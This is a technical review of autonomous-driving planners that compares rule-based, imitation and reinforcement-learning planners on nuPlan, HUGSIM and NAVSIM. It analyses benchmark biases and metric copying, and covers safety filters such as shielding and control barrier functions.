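Planners rank in nearly the opposite order in open-loop and closed-loop tests. nuPlan's open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded drive over up to eight seconds, so a planner that picks a different but equally good lane loses most of its points. The best open-loop planner, PDM-Open, is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about where other cars are. In closed-loop tests, its small errors add up until the car leaves the road.

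In two experiments, Dauner and colleagues made changes that raised the open-loop score but lowered the closed-loop score. They first made the IDM ten times more sluggish, which brought its forecasts closer to what humans did and raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48, while its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. They also trained a network to shift PDM-Closed's planned path towards the human's. When the network could change only the part more than two seconds ahead, the open-loop score doubled to 84 and the driving stayed the same, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. When it could change the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. The open-loop score therefore mostly rewarded predictions about the later part of the path, which the controller never used.

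### Learned planners catch up

Better imitation closed part of the gap. Diffusion Planner, a network that starts from a random path and refines it step by step, scored 89.6 in non-reactive traffic but only 82.7 in reactive traffic, according to Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. Their own planner, CaRL, does not imitate anybody. It learned by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, with the reward

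rₜ = (share of the route completed in step t) × (penalty factors) − T.

Speeding and similar offences shrink the penalty factors. A crash ends the run, so the car earns no further reward. T is a small extra penalty for the worst failures. Earlier rewards often compared the car's speed and position with those a hand-written planner would choose. One popular version taught cars to wait at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned easy reward. CaRL's reward leaves out comparisons with a planner. The network also learns to recover from its own mistakes, because it trains on their results.

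The learned planner CaRL scored 91.3 in non-reactive and 90.6 in reactive traffic, against 92.8 and 92.1 for the symbolic planner PDM-Closed, whose lead had shrunk to 1.5 points in both modes. CaRL made more progress but had slightly more collisions, and it took 14 milliseconds per plan, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) ran both planners themselves for *When Planners Meet Reality*, and the two tied at 93 in reactive traffic. The two planners drive about equally well in ordinary scenarios.

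In the CARLA simulator, which has artificial towns and staged emergencies, the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73 points and CaRL scored 64. But PDM-Lite gets the type and setup of each upcoming emergency directly from the simulator, and it has special rules for each type. No perception system could supply this information, so the nine-point gap is weak evidence that rule-based planning is itself better.

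### Does the score favour PDM-Closed?

One way to estimate how much PDM-Closed gains from its near-copy of nuPlan's scoring formula is to compare it with a planner that lacks one. Look ran a textbook planner on nuPlan that also compares candidate paths along the route but scores them with its own formula. It scored 90.0 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. The two planners differ in other ways too, but this suggests that copying the metric adds a few points, which could easily explain a lead of 1.5 points but not the twenty-point lead of 2023.

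CaRL had similar help, though, since it trained in nuPlan's simulator with a reward that penalizes much the same failures as the score. Training against a score can also have side effects. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved the score and progress of Plan-R1, a driving network first trained by imitation, but also produced sharper peaks in jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. Plan-R1's final scores were 88.9 and 87.7, still below PDM-Closed's.

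Karnchanachari and colleagues also worry that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because the cars around it follow a similar rule. Any such advantage is small, since the IDM planner scored 77 in reactive traffic and 76 when all other cars replayed their recorded movements.

The progress part of the score penalises careful planners because it compares them with human drivers, who often broke the speed limit. A version of PDM-Closed that drives identically had a progress score of about 90 to 92 out of 100, which lowers its overall score by up to three points, and some of that loss comes from obeying the law. This kind of bias can be much larger in other tests. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested their own optimising planner on 150 scenarios from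 another collection of recordings. Its average was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human's on sixteen rules about safety and traffic law, but 10.1 points worse on two rules that measured closeness to the human's path.

### The hard scenarios

Many comparisons use a second set, Test14-hard, and this one is biased against PDM-Closed. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, its creators ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of the 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored lowest.

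Suppose two equally good planners each fail 10 out of 100 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If someone picks the 20 worst scenarios for the first planner, all ten of its failures are among them, and it passes only half. The second planner fails about two of the 20 and passes 90%, so it looks far better even though the two are equally good. Test14-hard is therefore a poor basis for ranking PDM-Closed against other planners, but it can still be useful for comparing those planners with each other.

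Some of PDM-Closed's failures, however, come from its design rather than bad luck. It cannot change lanes, so scenarios that call for a lane change tend to end up in the hard set. This loss belongs to E in the earlier sum, the term for behaviour the planner cannot express, and engineers can repair it without any learning. *RAD-LAD* (2026) introduces RAD, a rule-based planner that can change lanes and find a new route. RAD scored 80.5 on the hard set in reactive traffic, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) report 80.8 for SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed with lane changes, and Look's textbook planner reached 79.3. CaRL scored 85 in the runs of Hagedorn and colleagues, so adding lane changes to the rules can close more than half of the gap between PDM-Closed and CaRL.

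The hard set also affects how newer planners compare with PDM-Closed. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its learned planner beat PDM-Closed by 85.6 to 84.5 on average over six nuPlan settings. PDM-Closed scored 65.1 and 75.2 in the two settings that use the hard set, and at least 90 in the other four. On Val14 in reactive traffic, the new planner was about five points behind. Another learned planner from October 2026, in *GRID-Planner* (2026), scored 82.6 on Val14 and 71.2 on the hard set in reactive traffic, below PDM-Closed on both. These may not be the best results a learned planner can achieve, since *Mosaic* (2026) names another system, GIGAFLOW, as the strongest learned planner on nuPlan.

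### Do the results hold in more realistic traffic?

In reactive mode, the simulated cars respond only to the vehicle ahead, so they never make room for a car trying to merge. In 2025, two groups instead used networks trained on recorded traffic to drive the simulated cars, and got opposite results for some of the same planners.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a network that generates the movements of the cars most likely to interact with the tested car. The rest replay their recordings. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a network that predicts each car's next movement from the scene around it. Both groups ran the hard set with the old traffic and then with the new:

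| Planner | Old traffic → nuPlan-R traffic | Old traffic → SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 → 67.3 | 76 → 74 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 → 75.7 | 68 → 63 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 → 73.4 | 59 → 58 |
| Replay of the human's path | 68.8 → 85.9 | 69 → 64 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners, and that rule-based ones had benefited from the simple behaviour of the cars in the old traffic. The last row suggests another explanation. It replays the human driver's recorded path, which cannot react to other cars and so scores well only if the traffic moves roughly as it did in the recording. Compared with the old traffic, this path scored 17 points higher in nuPlan-R and five points lower with SMART. The traffic in nuPlan-R therefore seems to stay close to the recordings, which are also what an imitating network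 has learned from.

Diffusion Planner also beats PDM-Closed on the hard set in the older non-reactive mode, where all other cars replay their recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues list scores of 76.0 and 65.1 for that mode, almost the same as in nuPlan-R. So the reversal may have less to do with how well the planners negotiate with other drivers than with how closely the scene follows the recording. It is also limited to hard scenarios, since PDM-Closed still led Diffusion Planner by 90.6 to 88.5 on a random selection of nuPlan-R tests.

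It is hard to say which simulated traffic is more realistic. Hagedorn and colleagues show that SMART's cars stay within 0.75 m of the recorded paths on average over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for the older simulated cars. But once the tested car does something the human driver didn't, there is no recording of how the other cars would have responded.

CaRL did best in SMART traffic. It beat PDM-Closed by one point on Val14 (90 to 89) and by eight on the hard set (82 to 74). Lane changes explain less of the difference here, since SPDM can make them and scored only 75.0. CaRL may be better at dealing with other drivers in these scenarios, but SPDM builds its candidates much as PDM-Closed does, so the way the set was chosen probably still lowers its score.

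Hagedorn and colleagues also report that when SMART traffic replaced the old traffic on the hard set, rule-based planners lost 4.5 points on average and imitation-based planners lost 2.8. The rule-based group contained only two planners, the plain IDM, which lost seven points, and PDM-Closed, which lost two. Its average therefore mostly reflects the limits of IDM, a formula that ignores neighbouring lanes.

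### Unfamiliar towns and dense traffic

All of these rankings come from cities that also appear in the training data. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of Urban Driver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities. In reactive traffic it scored 57 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The score of a planner that takes each lane's direction from a map should drop much less, but they did not test one. The network was also weak by current standards, and newer ones may do better in cities they weren't trained on.

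Dense traffic provides a test with both kinds of planner. The benchmark interPlan adds cars to recorded scenes, and thirty of its scenarios require a lane change, ten each at low, medium and high density. With SMART traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues found:

| Planner | Type | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 59 | 58 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 62 | 54 | 46 |
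| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 69 | 49 | 29 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 34 | 37 | 42 |

They conclude that learned planners fail abruptly when pushed beyond their limits, while rule-based ones maintain reasonable basic behaviour. PlanCNN fits this description very well and CaRL fairly well, but PlanTF does not, since it was mediocre at every density. Each group had ten scenarios, so two extra crashes could account for CaRL's drop from 49 to 29.

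The rule-based planners' scores include points for driving safely in the wrong lane, because neither the IDM nor PDM-Closed can change lanes. For a passenger, this means a missed turn, which is much better than a collision but is not a successful lane change.

Planners that can change lanes did considerably better. When Distelzweig and colleagues ran the same thirty scenarios with SMART traffic, SPDM averaged 63, against 54 for PDM-Closed and 49 for CaRL. Their own hybrid system, BIBeR, averaged 70. It starts with a network's forecasts of what the other drivers might do, then repeatedly adjusts the likelihood of each car's possible paths, including its own, to fit how the others would probably respond. This lets it plan on another driver making room, which a fixed forecast rules out. However, BIBeR took about 257 milliseconds per plan, and 172 even before the first adjustment, both longer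 than nuPlan's 100-millisecond planning interval.

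## Which drives better from camera images?

On nuPlan, every planner receives the correct position of every car. A real vehicle has to estimate these positions from its sensors, and the results include missed objects, phantom objects and positions that jump between frames. Perfect data removes these errors for both rule-based and learned planners, but it probably helps the rule-based ones more, because they assume each detection is correct. An end-to-end policy trained on images can learn which details are reliable, and it can use details that no object list contains. A fairer test has both systems drive from the same camera images, so that detection errors count in the rule-based planner's score.

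### A simulator made from real drives

A closed-loop test of this kind needs a simulator that can produce realistic images from places the recording car never visited. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds one from more than 70 recorded drives. It turns each recording into a 3D model made of many small coloured blobs, from which a computer can quickly render new camera views. The simulator moves the car according to the car's plan, then renders the next images from its new position.

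HUGSIM also inserts extra cars. *PlanWAM* (2026) breaks down the 436 public scenarios into 80 easy ones with no inserted car, 157 medium ones that typically add one car at constant speed, 96 hard ones with more obstructive cars, and 103 extreme ones with cars that try to cause a crash. An attacking car predicts where the tested car is heading and picks a path that comes close to it.

The score for a run, multiplied by 100, is

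R · average over all steps of [NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · comfort) / 7],

where R is the share of the route completed, NC and DAC drop to 0 for a collision or for leaving the road, and TTC measures the time to a possible collision. A run ends at the first collision, so a car that drives perfectly for half the route and then hits something scores just under 50.

### Sixteen planners on the same perception

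UniAD (2023) has separate networks that track objects, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas other vehicles will occupy. Its learned planner uses the internal features of these networks, and a final step pushes the path away from areas predicted to be occupied. Look kept all of this running and replaced only the finished plan with one from a textbook planner. The textbook planners received UniAD's detected objects and forecasts, its masks of the drivable area, the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight, but no detailed map.

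Each planner combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to decide how to drive along it. The reference line follows the road and ignores obstacles. A\* searches a grid of half-metre cells, hybrid A\* searches only paths that a car can steer, and RRT\* grows a tree of random points. To turn a path into a timed plan, the lattice method compares many smooth curves, the optimiser adjusts the car's controls, the speed search keeps the path fixed and varies only the speed, and the dynamic window compares arcs that the car could start within half a second. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and the textbook planners scored:

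| Path | Lattice | Optimiser | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's planner, but the average across all sixteen was 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's. Only two combinations made large gains. Anyone choosing a planner by its results on other benchmarks would have missed both, because the lattice on the road's centre or reference line did best on nuPlan and on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. That lattice gained 2.8 points on HUGSIM.

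Choosing the best of sixteen after seeing the scores also tends to exaggerate its advantage, but that can't explain much of a 9.7-point gain with a standard error of 1.4, especially as the runner-up gained 9.0. Look also used the nuScenes settings on HUGSIM without tuning them.

### How the best planner works

The winning planner first determines where the road goes. It generates a fan of curves from the car, discards those that don't match the commanded direction, and keeps the one that stays longest on UniAD's predicted road. Its goal is a point on this curve just beyond what the car can reach in three seconds.

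Hybrid A\* then searches for a path to the goal. Like ordinary A\*, it always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Ordinary A\* moves between grid cells and can return a path with corners too sharp for a car. Hybrid A\* also tracks the car's heading, extends each path by short arcs within the car's turning limits, and checks whether the whole car would clear each obstacle.

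At this stage the planner treats only stationary objects as obstacles. It leaves moving cars to the optimiser, along with any stopped car directly ahead in the lane, which may just be waiting in traffic. The optimiser compares the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast positions of the other cars. Because it can get stuck on a poor solution, it starts from several guesses: the planner's path, copies of that path shifted left and right, and a plan to brake. It returns the best-scoring result without a collision.

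The optimiser scored 35.6 with the plain reference line, and hybrid A\* scored 35.1 with the lattice method, so neither achieved much of the gain without the other.

### Which hazards the planner handles better

Look sorted the scenarios by what the inserted car does:

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
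| Comes towards the tested car | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No inserted car | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the tested car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the textbook planner. Zhou and colleagues had already noticed that learned systems often detect a car ahead but swerve only when very close to it. Since the recordings used for training contain no collisions, a network has few examples of what to do when the way ahead is blocked. The textbook planner doesn't need such examples because avoiding obstacles is part of its search.

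When another car steers at the tested vehicle, UniAD's forecasts miss the turn, and the outcome depends mostly on timing. In the cases where the textbook planner lost by the most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the attacking car arrived, while the textbook planner drove more slowly and was hit.

The textbook planner starts more cautiously than UniAD's planner, but this does not explain most of its gain. Every run begins at 1 m/s, and after one second it has reached 2.2 m/s, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. The textbook planner gained 14.6 points in the 110 scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed over the first four seconds, but only 4.0 points in the 133 where it was much slower.

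The standard errors are probably too small, because many of the 436 scenarios are variations on the same street. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, and its method for rebuilding moving objects can blur pedestrians. The results therefore provide little evidence about driving among pedestrians, where an object list leaves out more relevant information.

### Was the planner or the perception to blame?

When the textbook planner replaced UniAD's planner, it completed 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner had hit a car. Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner.

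This is reasonable, but the two planners did not have identical information. Once they drove differently, their cameras produced different images, and the network may detect a car from one position that it would miss from another. A slower car can also avoid a crash by arriving later. Some of the 31 may therefore be due more to luck than to better planning.

A better planner might prevent more than these 31 crashes (17% of the total), because both planners may have made a mistake in some of the 131 runs where both hit a car.

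### Newer learned models

UniAD is an old opponent by the standards of this field. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, tested a newer network on the same 436 scenarios. WA-JEPA first trains on driving videos, where it learns to predict a compressed description of the next few moments. It then learns to predict the scene and the car's own path together. Look compares it with the other systems by averaging the four levels of difficulty:

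| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| Best textbook planner, UniAD's perception | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| DrivoR, another network from 2026 | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| UniAD's planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |

WA-JEPA scored 3.1 points higher than the textbook planner overall but did worse in the hard scenarios. It is unclear from these scores whether WA-JEPA has better planning or better perception, because the textbook planner still relied on perception from 2023. Repeating Look's swap on WA-JEPA would be difficult because it predicts features and a path, not a list of objects that a planner could use, so someone would have to add a detector first.

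Later results are mixed. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.5 on HUGSIM for a network that combines language and video models, about the same as the best textbook planner. *Latent-WAM++* (November 2026) reports 30.1, below UniAD's score.

The highest published score in Look's comparison is 54.7, for the camera-based network in *TerraTransfer++* (2026). That score comes from a different version of the test, and UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions. The network also adapts to HUGSIM's artificial images and uses the end of the recorded route as its goal. Still, its 13-point lead over the textbook planner is larger than the 8.8-point spread in UniAD's scores, so the best learned systems have probably overtaken a textbook planner that relies on UniAD's perception.

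### Passing the human score on NAVSIM

A camera-based network has also scored higher than human drivers on NAVSIM. In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, DriveRL, with true object positions from nuPlan. They then trained a camera-only network, DriveZero, to copy the paths the teacher would take. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, and another network estimates how well each would score on NAVSIM and picks the best. DriveZero uses no hand-written planner while driving.

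On nuPlan's Val14, the teacher alone scored 95.2 in non-reactive traffic and 94.3 in reactive traffic, over two points more than PDM-Closed in each mode. The best learned planner therefore now leads that rule-based planner even with perfect perception.

NAVSIM uses real camera images and asks for a single plan. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, a simple simulator then drives the car along this plan for four seconds among recorded traffic, and the score is

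NC · DAC · (5 · progress + 5 · TTC + 2 · comfort) / 12.

*DriveZero* lists these results, with DriveZero-Scale as a version trained on 237,000 additional simulated scenes:

| System | Input | No collision | Stays on road | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL, the teacher | True objects | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | Cameras | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
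| DriveZero | Cameras | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Human driver | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | True objects | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

DriveZero-Scale scored higher than the human drivers because it made more progress, but it was less safe than they were on all three safety measures. If it had made only as much progress as the humans, it would have scored about 93. Its average collision score of 99.2 means it caused a collision in at least 0.8% of the roughly 12,000 test scenes, or nearly 100 scenes.

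The perfect human safety record results from how NAVSIM selects scenes. It leaves out every scene in which the human driver scored below 80, partly to remove labelling errors. A human who hit something, left the road or came too close to a collision could score at most 58, so none of those scenes remain. In the remaining scenes, human drivers can lose points almost only on progress, which NAVSIM measures against what PDM-Closed could achieve in the same scene. *DriveZero* shows examples in which the human waited although the road was clear. The network may have been right to go, but the driver may have had a reason to wait that the labels do not record.

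PDM-Closed's score of 89.1 probably understates how well it would drive if it could replan. It normally replans ten times a second, but NAVSIM makes it commit to one plan for four seconds, and its simple forecasts of other road users get worse over that time. DriveZero also has an advantage because it learned to choose paths by predicting the NAVSIM score, although PDM-Closed has a similar one.

More recent networks use the score even more directly. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn each recorded human path into thousands of alternatives, score them in simulation, and train their network on the best. Their network reached 95.6 in November.

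### When the two benchmarks disagree

A high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good driving over a longer distance. DrivoR scores 93.7 on NAVSIM and WA-JEPA scores 91.8, but WA-JEPA leads by almost ten points on HUGSIM. NAVSIM cannot detect errors that build up, because each test stops after four seconds and the network gets no new images during it. Other road users do not react to the car, and the score does not cover traffic lights or stop signs. HUGSIM does test whether a car can recover from its own errors, but its score also omits traffic lights, and the benchmark deliberately includes many more attacking drivers than a car would meet on an ordinary road.

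A harder version of NAVSIM covers some of these gaps. It adds penalties for running red lights and for abrupt changes between successive plans, and a second stage moves the car away from its recorded position and renders new images. DriveZero scored 51.5 and DriveZero-Scale 57.1, compared with 56.6 for PDM-Closed and 55.6 for DriveRL. *TerraTransfer++* reports 62.1 for its own learned teacher, which, like PDM-Closed, has true object data. DriveZero-Scale had to find the other cars in its camera images, while PDM-Closed received their exact positions, so their near tie favours the network.

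## What happens when rules are added to the same learned policy?

DriveZero-Scale and PDM-Closed differ in perception, training data and almost everything else, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of rules. A more controlled experiment tests one trained network alone and then with a rule-based step between its output and the steering. The perception, training data and weights stay the same, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from the added step.

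This experiment shows whether rules help a particular network, but it doesn't establish whether the best hybrid system beats the best end-to-end policy. A network designed to rely on rules can also perform very badly without them. GameFormer, whose developers intended a trajectory optimiser to finish its plans, scores 80 on nuPlan with the optimiser and 13 without it.

### Selecting, replacing and adjusting

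The driving planner PLUTO selects among a network's proposals. Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024), in *PLUTO*, describe five steps:

1. The network proposes many paths, gives each a confidence score, and forecasts how other road users will move.
2. The program keeps the 20 paths with the highest confidence.
3. It simulates how the car would actually follow each one.
4. A hand-written scorer rates the results for progress, comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, and rejects any path that would cause a crash.
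5. The car follows the path with the highest value of (rule score) + 0.3 · (network's confidence).

This step never changes a path. The version for Diffusion Planner is a little more flexible because it also creates and scores shifted copies of the network's path.

Shielding replaces an unsafe action with a permitted one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Before the controller starts, a program finds the states from which the controller can always avoid failure, for any flows within these ranges. The shield then permits only actions that lead to such states. It blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because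 three seconds of inflow could add six litres. When the tank is nearly empty, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain three. Between these limits, the learned controller can do whatever saves the most energy. The guarantee holds only for the assumed flows, so the tank could overflow if three litres per second came in.

A control barrier function makes the smallest change to an action that keeps the system safe. Engineers write a function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the small optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step:

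minimise over v: ‖v − v_policy‖², subject to h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state).

Here v_policy is the action the policy proposes, v is the action the robot carries out, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. A model of the robot predicts the next state for each v. The constraint lets h shrink by at most a fixed share of its value per step, so h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and h is its distance from a wall in metres. With ρ = 0.9, the filter limits the robot's speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to its distance in metres. If the policy always commands 1 m/s, the robot moves at that speed two metres from the wall but at only 0.5 m/s half a metre away. Travelling from two metres to half a metre takes about 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 without the filter. With ρ = 0.98, the same trip takes 6.9 seconds. If the model is right, both settings guarantee that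 the robot never hits the wall, so most of the delay with ρ = 0.98 adds no protection.

### Gains on nuPlan

Several groups have tested driving networks on nuPlan with and without a selection step. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) reports the results for Diffusion Planner and for PLUTO on the hard set, and *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) those for a newer network, Flow Planner. The other figures come from Cheng and colleagues. Each cell gives the score without rules, then with them:

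| Network | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | Hard set, replayed | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 → 94.3 | 82.8 → 92.9 | 76.0 → 78.9 | 69.2 → 82.0 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 → 94.3 | 83.3 → 92.4 | 76.5 → 78.6 | 70.4 → 80.3 |
| PLUTO | 89.0 → 93.2 | 80.0 → 92.1 | 70.0 → 80.1 | 59.7 → 76.9 |
| PlanTF | 85.3 → 90.0 | 77.1 → 88.1 | – | – |

Adding rules raised the learned policy's score in every case. On Val14, the gain was about four points in replayed traffic and nine to twelve in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner with rules also scored higher in all four settings than PDM-Closed, which applies similar rules to hand-made candidates, so both the network and the rules contributed to the result.

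Diffusion Planner also makes the network's output less random in the version with rules, because steadier proposals are easier for the rules to judge. This is a small flaw in the comparison, since some of the gain may come from the reduced randomness.

Two of these papers also list 76.9 as PLUTO's score with rules on Val14 in reactive traffic, which would mean that rules made PLUTO slightly worse. The number is probably a copying error, since PLUTO has the same score on the hard set. *FlowDrive* (2025) lists 89.9 instead, and Look lists 89.7.

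The rules probably help more in reactive traffic because it creates situations that the recordings do not contain. All four networks learned by imitation, and when the simulated cars stop following the recording, the scene no longer matches what the human driver faced. The rules check each path against the cars' current positions, whether or not the scene resembles the training data. Adding rules shrank the gap between Diffusion Planner's scores in the two kinds of traffic from 7.1 points to 1.4.

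Better networks seem to gain less from added rules. *PlanScope* (2024) improved PLUTO's network and raised its score without rules from 89.0 to 91.3. With rules, the improved version scored 93.6, only 0.4 points above the original with rules. *PlanScope* attributes this smaller difference mainly to the limits of the selection step.

### How much comes from copying the benchmark's score?

The selection rules check much the same things as nuPlan's own score, so part of the gain may only reflect knowledge of the test. If that were the whole explanation, choosing by the rules alone should work very well. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 280 scenarios outside Val14:

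| How PLUTO chooses its path | Score | No collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 91.7 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 91.3 |
| Rule score alone | 90.6 | 96.8 | 80.3 | 98.4 |
| Both | 93.6 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

The rule score alone did slightly worse than the network. It favoured paths that made fast progress but were less smooth and caused more collisions. This looks like the planner overfitting that Arumugam and colleagues describe, where a planner picks options that its model scores too highly. Adding the network's confidence to the score penalises paths a human driver would be unlikely to choose, which may remove many of the overrated ones.

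Knowledge of the scoring metric still helps a planner. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) marks the planners in its comparison that use prior knowledge or rules about scoring. Its own network, which uses neither, scored 90.5 in replayed traffic and 83.9 in reactive traffic. CaRL scored higher in both modes without any rules while driving, helped by a reward that Jaeger and colleagues had matched to the benchmark's metric. DriveRL, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored higher than Diffusion Planner with rules added. Training can therefore provide much of what the selection step adds.

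Look's results suggest that copying the metric adds roughly three points to a rule-based planner's score. If copying adds as much here, it could explain most of the four-point gain in replayed traffic but less than half of the gain in reactive traffic. A better test would give Diffusion Planner a selection rule written by people who had never seen nuPlan's scoring formula.

Rules can also come from data. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) fits the parameters of logical driving rules to human demonstrations. These rules can express, for example, when a car may exceed the speed limit to overtake safely. The learned rules selected better plans than expert-written rules or neural networks across interactive and non-interactive scenarios. Selection rules can therefore be useful without copying a benchmark's metric, although engineers lose some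 control over the rules when the parameters are learned.

### When rules make driving worse

Adding rules can make the ride less comfortable even when it raises the total score. When Cheng and colleagues added the rule-based selection step to PLUTO, its collision score on Val14 rose from 96.2 to 98.3, but its comfort score fell from 96.4 to 91.9 because the car made more emergency stops.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* also compares planners under harsher conditions, using about 200 hours of recordings from a small, slow delivery vehicle that often uses bicycle lanes and passes close to pedestrians. The researchers retrained the networks and adjusted the vehicle's dimensions, but kept nuPlan's metrics. PLUTO scored 87.8 without its rule-based selection step and 83.5 with it, a drop of 4.3 points. The rules also made it less safe, lowering its collision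 score from 92.7 to 89.0.

The rule score should have resembled the metric here too, but the selection step still chose worse paths than the network. The paper attributes the poor results of PLUTO and other planners to designs tailored to nuPlan. GameFormer, by contrast, rose from 22.4 to 51.4 with its optimiser because its unfinished paths needed so much correction. Diffusion Planner scored highest, reaching 92.1 without rules. Its developers did not report a version with rules on this vehicle, so these results don't show whether their own selection step would have helped or hurt.

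An incomplete set of rules can remove one danger and create another. Diffusion Planner can also use rules as guidance, which pushes the path towards a lower rule penalty while the network is generating it. In one example, a rule against collisions made the car swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Adding a rule about staying on the road fixed this.

### Safety filters in continuous control

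Outside driving, researchers often measure task performance and safety separately. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both for a cart that has to balance a pole:

| Method | Task reward | Share of steps outside the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 88.5 | 23.0% |
| Learned policy with a barrier filter | 88.6 | 0.0% |
| Learned policy with a penalty for violations | 54.4 | 21.8% |

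The filter removed every measured violation without lowering the reward. Penalising violations during training lowered the reward by 34 points on average and hardly improved safety, although results varied greatly between the three training runs. The pole is an easy case because its motion is simple. Across the paper's environments, the main predictor of the filter's success was how accurately its model predicted the next state.

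*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not lower the best score a safe policy can achieve. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. If a policy trained with the filter gets within ε of the best score possible under it, and the same filter stays on afterwards, the combined system is within ε of the best score that any completely safe policy can achieve. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the filtered policies had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or beat that of unfiltered ones.

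The theorem compares the filtered system only with other safe policies. If a dangerous shortcut earns more reward, an unfiltered policy can still score higher. Real filters are also rarely perfect. For instance, a filter that assumes the worst about every car's brakes blocks many actions that would have been safe, and the theorem puts no limit on how much this lowers performance.

### Filtering during training or only in use

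A policy trained without its filter may keep choosing actions that the filter blocks. Suppose a pillar stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the policy steers straight at the goal. The barrier filter removes the part of the movement that points at the pillar, which leaves no movement at all, so the robot slows down, stops safely in front of the pillar and stays stuck there permanently. Oh and colleagues describe a related problem called chattering, in which the policy repeatedly tries an unsafe action, the filter overrides it, and the system swings back and forth.

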